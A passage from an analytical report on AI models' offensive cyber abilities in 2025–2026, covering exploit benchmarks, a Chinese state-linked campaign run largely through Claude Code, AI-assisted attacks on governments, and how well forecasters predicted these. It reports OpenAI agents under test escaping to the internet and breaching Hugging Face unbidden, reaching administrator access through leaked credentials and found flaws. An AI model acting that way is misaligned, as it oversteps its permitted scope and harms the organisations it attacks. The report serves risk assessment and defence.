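| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 times |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 times |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 3.5 times |
| 20 newer V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 11 times |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | not measurable |

The gap between Sol and Astra could be a modest step or a large jump, depending on the test. The rise is largest on the newest flaws, where contamination is least likely. But 20 flaws is a small set, and OpenAI says Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol, so any shared limit on run length would have held Sol back more.

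Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% strongly suggests contamination, though other differences between the tests could also explain it. The newer flaws may be harder. The new test's headline measure is also full code execution, whereas ExploitBench normally gives credit for each rung. If OpenAI's ExploitBench percentages include partial credit, Sol's score could fall steeply on the new test without any memorisation. Lee and Brumley's checks reject exploits that copy a fixed memory address, and caught 429 such submissions across all the models, but they don't stop a model from remembering the general approach in a published write-up.

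ExploitGym scores from different testers are not comparable either. Neowin reports OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, while Wang and colleagues recorded 120 successes, or 13.4%. The change of tester more than doubled the same model's odds of success, a larger effect than the step from Sol to Astra. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, so a specialised version of an older model had nearly reached Astra's score.

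Test results differ on when OpenAI's models improved most. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview, but OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third of the output tokens. This implies a large improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found, and concluded that Sol had crossed no new threshold. The results could differ because Sol had learned from material about ExploitBench's older flaws, or because it had made a real improvement that was specific to V8.

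Astra crossed a threshold that Sol had not reached in browser tests, which was completing an exploit. SecurityWeek reports that Sol found bugs and some components of an exploit in tests on the code of Chromium and Firefox, but didn't build a complete one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, using flaws it discovered itself. It also gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system. OpenAI cites these results among its reasons for rating Astra as Critical. Experts led the assessments, so the effort behind each model's result may have differed.

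Astra also used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while working on the newer V8 flaws, so its score on those flaws reflects some skill at finding vulnerabilities as well as writing exploits.

### Whether exploit writing improved more than discovery

Epoch was more confident about Mythos Preview's jump in exploit writing than about its advance in finding flaws. The evidence for the jump is strong. Mythos Preview far outperformed Anthropic's earlier models on Firefox, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and it kept its lead when testers gave partial credit or turned on defences.

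Epoch's claim that Mythos Preview was also "much better than GPT-5.5" is true for hardened browser engines but less clearly true elsewhere. With defences off, GPT-5.5 had three-quarters as many successes as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym overall, and more on the Linux kernel. Much of the evidence for a leap comes from just two programs, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox.

The contrast between exploit writing and discovery partly reflects which tests were available. Epoch notes that no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so an equally large jump in discovery could have gone unmeasured.

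ExploitGym offers some indirect evidence about how well models discover flaws, because they sometimes recovered the flag through a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times, Mythos Preview 69 times and Opus 4.6 21 times. Most of these flaws were close to the assigned one, but in a few cases the model rejected the assigned flaw as unusable and searched for another. Mythos Preview succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with assigned flaws but less often with others, which fits Epoch's view that Mythos Preview's advantage lay mainly in exploit writing. The evidence about discovery is weak, because a model that succeeds with the assigned flaw doesn't need to look for another.

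XBOW also found an improvement, with Mythos Preview's odds of finding a vulnerability roughly two to five times those of earlier models. The rise over Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym was twelvefold, but XBOW tested different software, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable.

A fairer comparison would test models on the same flaws with and without a description, as Fang and colleagues did in 2024. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws with a description and 7% without one, which suggested that finding a flaw was then harder than exploiting it, at least in simple web applications. Wang and colleagues built ExploitGym so that testers can withhold the description and the triggering input. Testing Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both ways would show how much of the 2026 rise came from models getting better at exploiting flaws and how much from getting better at finding them.

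## Attacks and intrusions outside the laboratory

In exploit tests, a model attacks a prepared target, and testers can repeat the test with each new release. Real attackers choose their own targets, often the weakest they can find, and nobody publishes a list of their failed attempts. The record of real attacks can therefore differ from the test scores, and in several cases it did.

In May 2025, when models were only beginning to solve expert-level exercises, attackers' use of AI still looked modest. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC thought attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to support their existing tactics, including researching vulnerabilities, studying victims, writing malicious software and deceiving people.

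### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Four months later, Anthropic found attackers relying on AI much more heavily. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code by a group it named GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), the group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a small number of them. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work that human hackers would normally do, including scanning networks, writing exploit code and organising stolen data, and that people stepped in only a handful of times per attempt.

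Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords. These errors required "careful validation of all claimed results", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to compare with a test score, because the remaining work may have been the hardest part. It is more useful for estimating how many attacks a group can run. If a model takes over 80% of the work, the same people can attack five times as many targets. At 90% they can attack ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many. A steady rise in models' share of the work could therefore cause a sudden surge in attacks. Checking the model's work reduces this gain. If a model does 90 hours of a 100-hour attack, but people spend 10 extra hours checking its results, the gain is fivefold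 instead of tenfold.

The figure comes from Anthropic alone, and the company didn't name the victims, so outsiders couldn't ask them what happened. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but presumably not the work they did elsewhere, so its estimate of Claude's share could easily be too high.

The campaign took place about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, by itself. The range may still have been a good test, because GTG-1002 had people to correct the model's mistakes and could succeed while failing at most of its targets. A model that fails most of the time on a range can still be useful to an attacker with many targets. With a 10% chance of success at each of 30 targets, for example, an attacker would expect to break into three.

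### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recognised the intruder as an autonomous agent system but didn't know which model it used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the models as its own five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

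OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards when the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in by combining login details that users had exposed online with flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

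The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of autonomous capability, because the target was a working company and nobody had deliberately created a route through its network for the agents to find. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, so it is much weaker evidence that the agents could have stayed hidden.

The attack was also the work of a large group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, examined the agents' transcripts and messages. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. In the joint projects that led to the attack, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

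A group of agents that share what they learn could succeed at an attack that every agent fails when tested alone, as in AISI's ranges. In a made-up example, an attack has ten steps, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of working out any given step. An agent working alone would almost never finish. If 700 agents share what they learn, the chance that at least one works out a given step is 97%, and the group completes all ten steps 74% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

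OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. That model is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part. One Sol agent repeated an exploit that other agents had developed and ran code on a worker, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get much further. This fits Sol's failure on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. The difference suggests that training for persistence and for working with other agents matters as well as size, although it could also reflect how many agents of each kind took part.

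OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the intrusion did not involve Astra, the model that OpenAI later rated as Critical.

The incident was one successful intrusion at one company, so it can't show how often such an attack would succeed. OpenAI says the agents also tried many things that failed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

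### Attacks on governments in autumn 2026

In the autumn, several governments reported attacks by people using AI tools. ARTEX, which connects language models to penetration-testing software, came up repeatedly. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026 and later stopped publishing the code, by which time copies were circulating. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

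The European Commission gave the firmest confirmation that its attackers used AI. It detected an attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission's investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign". He said the attackers had used a publicly available tool, but named neither the tool nor the attackers. Politico linked the attack to ARTEX, reporting that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had detected ARTEX.

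There is less evidence of AI use in the attack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred the use of AI from the "speed and nature of the activity" and from later investigations. Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts also work much faster than people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the government had not named the attackers or their tools, and that its assessment was not a final forensic conclusion. The department had found no evidence that customer data was lost, but was still investigating.

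Canada discovered on 25 November that someone had broken into its online system for export permits. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. Officials said only that the activity appeared to involve AI-enabled tools. According to KIOS's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), they did not identify the attackers or link the breach to the attacks in Europe and Britain. The three attacks happened around the same time but may be unrelated.

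None of the three governments said that AI had given the attackers new methods. Canada's officials said many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known and that AI helped attackers use them faster, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The NCSC took a similar view of the wider wave, in which ARTEX-like tools mostly go after easy openings such as default passwords, leaked login details and configuration mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

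The attacks could still be fast and serious. Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* (2026) quotes an FBI notice saying that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According to the notice, the tool also lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

The public record doesn't show that the autumn attackers were nearly as skilled as the Astra models were on Zero Energy, and attacks through default passwords don't require that level of skill.

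### How large the wave was

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Its latest annual figures end on 31 August, so they don't cover that period. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* puts the year's total at 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's help and 80 were nationally significant. Most successful attacks in that year still relied on known vulnerabilities, weak login details and deception, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

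Private companies also reported a sharp rise in breaches. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* (2026) relays a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which reported 30 to 100% more breach activity than a year earlier. Kroll recorded an increase of 72%. Sygnia, which helps companies respond to attacks, said there were three times as many attacks in October as in the previous October. These figures cover breaches of all kinds, so they are good evidence of a surge in attacks but don't show how much of it AI caused.

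If AI did cause much of the surge, better models are only one possible reason. ARTEX had been freely available only since July, and open models were also improving, with Kimi K3 finishing The Last Ones by about August. A free tool and a capable open model would each have made attacks cheaper, but they arrived too close together to tell from the timing which mattered more. Investigators could learn more by identifying the models attackers had connected to ARTEX. If many were a year old, the tool would be the better explanation.

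### Why incidents are a poor guide to the shape of growth

A steady fall in the cost of attacks can cause a sudden rise in their number, because many targets can become profitable at once. Suppose a thousand organisations are each worth $500 to an attacker, and the cost of attacking one starts at $3,200 and halves every six months. After a year the cost is still $800, so nobody attacks. Six months later it is $400, and all thousand are worth attacking. Real targets differ in value, which would spread the attacks out, but many small organisations have similar systems and weaknesses, so attacks on them could still cluster.

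Restricted access can hide a sharp rise in capability. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above trend, to selected partners in April 2026, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to five months later. Safeguards on publicly released models can also hide a rise. If attackers mostly use open models, incidents will reflect what the best closed models could do some months earlier. A jump in the capability of one company's model may never appear in the attacks if open models catch up gradually.

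The record also depends on who can detect the attacks. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service, but no developer can detect a group in this way if it runs an open model on its own computers. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been retraining open models to suit their intelligence needs. Victims can look for signs of AI in their logs, but even Hugging Face, which reconstructed more than 17,000 events, could not tell which model had attacked it. Attackers who slowed their agents to a human pace would be even harder to recognise.

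Investigators also find more cases of an attack tool when they know to look for it. CERT-EU and the FBI both published warnings about ARTEX in November. Organisations that read them would be more likely to recognise the tool in their own systems, including in attacks from months earlier. The number of known cases could then jump without any new attacks.

Delays in disclosure can also make a timeline of announcements look more abrupt than a timeline of the attacks themselves. The attacks on the Commission, the British department and Canada all became public between 19 and 30 November. But the Commission had known about its attack for four weeks and confirmed it only after Politico reported it, and Canada had detected suspicious activity over several weeks. The public learned of GTG-1002 about two months after Anthropic noticed it.

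A continuous measure, such as how quickly intruders act, avoids some of these problems. Research by the insurer QBE, cited by BolNews, found that attackers can now go from first access to exploitation within 30 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes in 2021. If the time had fallen steadily, it would have halved roughly every three years, far more slowly than time horizons on cyber tests have doubled. But more than half of that period came before models could reliably complete beginner exercises, and two figures five years apart aren't enough to tell whether most of the fall came at the end.

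## What was predicted, and whether weak results gave warning

People can forecast that capability will rise, how fast it will rise, when it will reach a given level, or what new behaviour will appear, and each kind of forecast helps with different decisions. A hospital that knows only that AI will get better at hacking has a reason to keep watching. If it also knows that a model will probably be able to break into a hardened network by the end of 2026, it can decide which old systems to replace first. If it expects models to invent new methods of attack, it knows not to rely on tools that recognise only old methods.

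Forecasters mostly got the direction right but expected too slow a pace. They were worst at dates and at foreseeing new behaviour.

### Judgements made when models were weak

Some early statements that look wrong today described the models of the time and were not forecasts. In April 2024, Meta's researchers concluded that existing language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. A month later, AISI reported that models could solve very few university-level exercises. Anyone who took these findings as evidence of a lasting limit went further than the researchers had.

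In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC predicted that over the next two years AI would help attackers mainly with deceiving people, studying targets and stealing data. The agency expected AI to give states and organised criminals minimal help with lateral movement (getting from one machine to others on the same network), and novices none. It thought exploit writing and vulnerability research would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term, so any limited benefit would go to already capable attackers.

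This prediction held up for most of the two years. In November 2024, the best models still failed every task that AISI rated practitioner level or above. The clearest exception was the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025, in which Claude carried out most of the operation. Anthropic believes a state sponsored the group, which fits the NCSC's view of who would benefit.

The NCSC was less accurate about where the ability would come from. It thought the main barrier was good training data. A state with a large enough store of malware, it said, might train its own model to write malware that evades detection. But it also saw a "realistic possibility" that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread. This is roughly what happened, since Help Net Security describes the models that broke into Zero Energy as general-purpose language models. Anyone who followed the NCSC's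 main argument would have watched for secret government models and paid too little attention to commercial releases.

The assessment also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". The NCSC's glossary gives artificial general intelligence as its example of transformative AI, and the reasoning models of late 2024 fell well short of that, so their release does not excuse any later misses.

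The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, made a bolder prediction. It said that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and by December 2026 AISI had watched two models take over Zero Energy without help.

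This forecast was wrong about what models could do, but it may still be right about what criminals and states would do. GTG-1002 kept people in the loop, no attacker directed the agents at Hugging Face, and Zero Energy was a simulation.

A single miss is also weak evidence of poor judgement. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, so events that the NCSC calls unlikely should happen fairly often. In the same assessment, the NCSC correctly warned that "Technical surprise is likely", but this gave readers nothing specific to prepare for.

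The NCSC was much better at predicting how attackers would use AI. It expected them to repurpose open models, exploit known flaws in unpatched systems and carry out more attacks of familiar kinds. It also expected skilled criminals to turn AI-enabled penetration-testing tools into services that novices could use. The attacks of autumn 2026 were much like this, and many involved ARTEX and relied on weak passwords and known flaws. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of the rise may be because victims knew what to look for.

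The cyber agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a more urgent warning in June 2026. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that they thought attackers could use powerful AI models within months. The warning was accurate about the autumn surge, since attackers were using ARTEX by August. However, it came nine months after GTG-1002 carried out the first serious attack.

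People can also draw opposite lessons from the same weak result. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, held one in April 2025. According to its account, relayed in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams did, but people far outperformed them on the final multi-step challenges. Hack The Box pointed to this limitation when it launched a product for testing AI agents. Petrov and Volkov, who seem to have studied the same contest, concluded that testers had been underestimating AI. The weakness on multi-step problems was real, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack.

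### Forecasts with numbers

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes very rapid progress. They also reported some results from a survey of forecasts for 2025.

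The forecasts below cover maths (FrontierMath), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizons), so they are only indirect evidence about cyber forecasts. METR's time horizon is the closest comparison, because AISI uses the same method for cyber tasks.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
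| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters, according to Todd | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Todd | 6 hours by end of 2026 | On track in October 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |

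The last two forecasts were too high. Models already scored 72% on SWE-bench Verified when Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted 85%, which would have required the odds of success to more than double within months. The odds rose by only about 14%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on their measures was at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

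The Straits Times reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said advanced models were improving much faster than anyone had expected. They did improve much faster than most forecasters expected, but some people had expected AI in general to improve even faster.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who made this second mistake with cyber tests would have dismissed a rise from 2% to 4% as noise, when it could mean that the success rate had doubled.

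Uncertainty about the pace matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. AISI's estimate of how long the time horizon on cyber tasks takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and ITPro reports that AISI found even faster improvement among the strongest models released since. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 8-fold at the older rate and about 34-fold at the newer one, so a forecaster who used the older figure could be wrong by a factor of four from this alone.

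The NCSC's newer forecasts still look about two years ahead. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has projections to 2028, and *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Engadget reports that the NCSC has also advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, which would include the agency's own assessment of May 2025, about a year and a half after it was published.

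### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's risk ratings can also serve as warnings. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the rules behind the ratings, in December 2023 so that it could plan its response before models became dangerous.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes High as meaning that a model could eventually help with tasks such as complex intrusions or the development of zero-day exploits. For a Critical rating, OpenAI requires a model to meet at least one of two conditions:

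- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI warned in late 2025 that upcoming models might reach High, Infosecurity Magazine reports, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. On capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 had scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November. The odds of success grew more than eightfold in those three months, though part of the rise may reflect the switch from a general model to one specialised in coding.

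Seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Nobody could have told from the February rating whether a Critical model was seven months or three years away, because High covers a wide range of ability and the rating doesn't show where a model falls within it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same High rating shortly before Astra.

The first public sign that Astra might be Critical came 25 days before the rating, when OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after tests over the previous few days, so it seems to have had little more warning than the public.

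Even so, the 25 days gave OpenAI time to act. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first to a small group of testers.

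A company that needs to replace old systems can do little in 25 days. But because OpenAI restricted access, attackers could not simply start using Astra's full abilities in September. The more important deadline for defenders is when attackers get an equally capable model without those restrictions.

In its study of open-weight models, AISI estimated that they trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. If that lag holds, an open model should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. One should match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, between March and June. Diario TI reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models to reach this level during 2027. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about four months after Mythos Preview, which is at the short end of AISI's range.

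This lag is probably the most useful basis for defenders to forecast timing, because they can count from something that has already happened. It could still mislead them if open models take longer to match the best closed models on a hardened network than on short exercises. Attackers might also find ways round a closed model's safeguards, in which case they would not have to wait for an open model.

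The rating is a company's judgement of its own product, so outside tests are a useful check. In September, Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, yet the same model later solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Both findings can be right because the targets differed. But a company that relied on Irregular's finding might have underestimated the risk to its own hardened network.

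### AISI's prediction for Zero Energy

AISI's prediction about the Zero Energy range was the most clearly wrong. According to Engadget, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. According to Diario TI, it expected that no public model would complete it in 2026. Both versions were wrong, because OpenAI had released both Astra models by mid-November and AISI published their successes on 1 December.

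AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Engadget reports. The Straits Times quotes AISI as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it."

Few organisations were better placed to make this prediction than AISI, which had designed the range and had tested leading models for three years, often before their release. AISI had also kept raising its forecasts during 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare. If AISI could not predict the date to within a year, people with less information probably could not have either.

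Some of the error may have come from misjudging how hard the range was, because AISI did not know that the misconfigured router gave the models a head start. Without that head start, the models might have taken longer or failed, and the prediction might have looked more accurate.

Zero Energy took five months to build, which also made the prediction harder. At the doubling time AISI estimated in February, the length of tasks that models could complete would have roughly doubled in those months. If a designer makes a test slightly too hard for current models, newer models may be able to pass it by the time it is ready.

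Engadget gives neither a date nor a probability for the prediction, so it is hard to say how badly the prediction failed. The result was only mildly surprising if AISI had given a solution in 2026 a 30% chance, but a 2% chance would mean that AISI had seriously misjudged the models, the network or both.

### Behaviour that earlier tests could not show

AISI's earlier ranges gave little warning that models could do original security research. On a range with a planted route, a model could score zero or 100% without showing whether it could do such research.

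OpenAI had described this kind of ability beforehand. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, includes a condition about new attack strategies for the "Critical" level, though OpenAI may have revised the wording since. OpenAI described what to look for but did not estimate when it would appear.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more concrete sign. It showed that models could navigate a real network on their own, several months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. But about 700 agents took part, so the attack was weak evidence of what a single agent could do.

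Forecasters made a similar mistake about maths. Todd reports that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof.

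Maths and hacking differ enough that the comparison is only suggestive. But in both fields, people had many scores on problems with known solutions and very few on problems without them, so they had to guess how much harder the second kind would be for a model, and they overestimated the difference.

### How much notice the weak results gave

The best argument that weak results gave warning is that partial success usually came before complete success. The table lists when models first showed partial and complete success, and whether people could have known about the partial success in time.

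| Complete success | Earlier partial success | Time between them | Known in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert-level exercise, 2025 | 90% on non-expert and 36% on apprentice tasks, November 2024 | At least 5 months | Yes |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps, February 2026 | 2 months | Unclear |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, April 2026 | First progress inside the sandbox, February 2026 | 2 months | No |
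| Zero Energy, by November 2026 | None on this range | None | No |

The dates given for ExploitBench results are the models' release dates, not the test dates. Lee and Brumley published the benchmark only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so the partial progress of earlier models became visible too late to serve as a warning. The same may be true of some results on The Last Ones, because a tester can run an old model on a new range.

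Simple extrapolation would sometimes have worked well. On Cybench, the best score was 10% in early 2024, and o1 scored 35% that December. If the odds of success had grown by the same factor over the next year, the score would have reached about 72%. Actual scores in November 2025 were 82% to 89%, depending on the tester. A forecaster who used 25% instead of 35% for late 2024 would have predicted only 50%.

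These calculations benefit from hindsight, because a forecaster in 2024 would have had to choose Cybench and extrapolate the odds instead of the raw score. Both versions still correctly predict a large rise, which is much better than assuming models would stay weak.

Scores near zero make extrapolation much less reliable. AISI's best score on apprentice exercises went from under 9% in late 2023 to just over 10% in early 2024. If a forecaster had rounded these to 9% and 10%, three months apart, and assumed that the odds would keep growing at that rate, they would have predicted about 20% for late 2025. If the first score had been 7% instead of 9%, the same method would have predicted about 63%. The actual score was 50%.

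A difference of two percentage points in one early score therefore changes the forecast from far too low to somewhat too high. On a small set of exercises, luck could easily cause a difference of that size. The early results were compatible with both slow and very fast progress, so people who disagreed about the pace had no good way to settle it from the scores alone.

Poor elicitation made the early scores even less informative. GPT-4 Turbo scored near zero with Meta's prompt but 0.71 with Naptime's tools, so a forecast extrapolated from the first score would have started far too low. Better elicitation of existing models would have given an earlier warning than waiting for new ones.

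Fitted trends correctly predicted growth but underestimated its speed. AISI had to shorten its estimated doubling time, and the next leading models then beat the new trend too. A trend that analysts revise after each surprise can fit every past result and still predict the next one poorly, even though each revision may be a reasonable response to new data.

On balance, the weak results were good evidence that capability would rise and roughly in what order models would master different tasks, but they gave little indication of when. Results in the middle of a scale were more useful. For example, after its exercise score rose from 27% to 76%, OpenAI correctly warned that a High model might be close.

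The same difficulty applies to tests that models still fail. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored zero on the elite challenges in FrontierCyber, and nobody can tell from those scores alone whether the first success is two months or two years away. If Irregular publishes how far each model got, its markers of partial progress could narrow that range.
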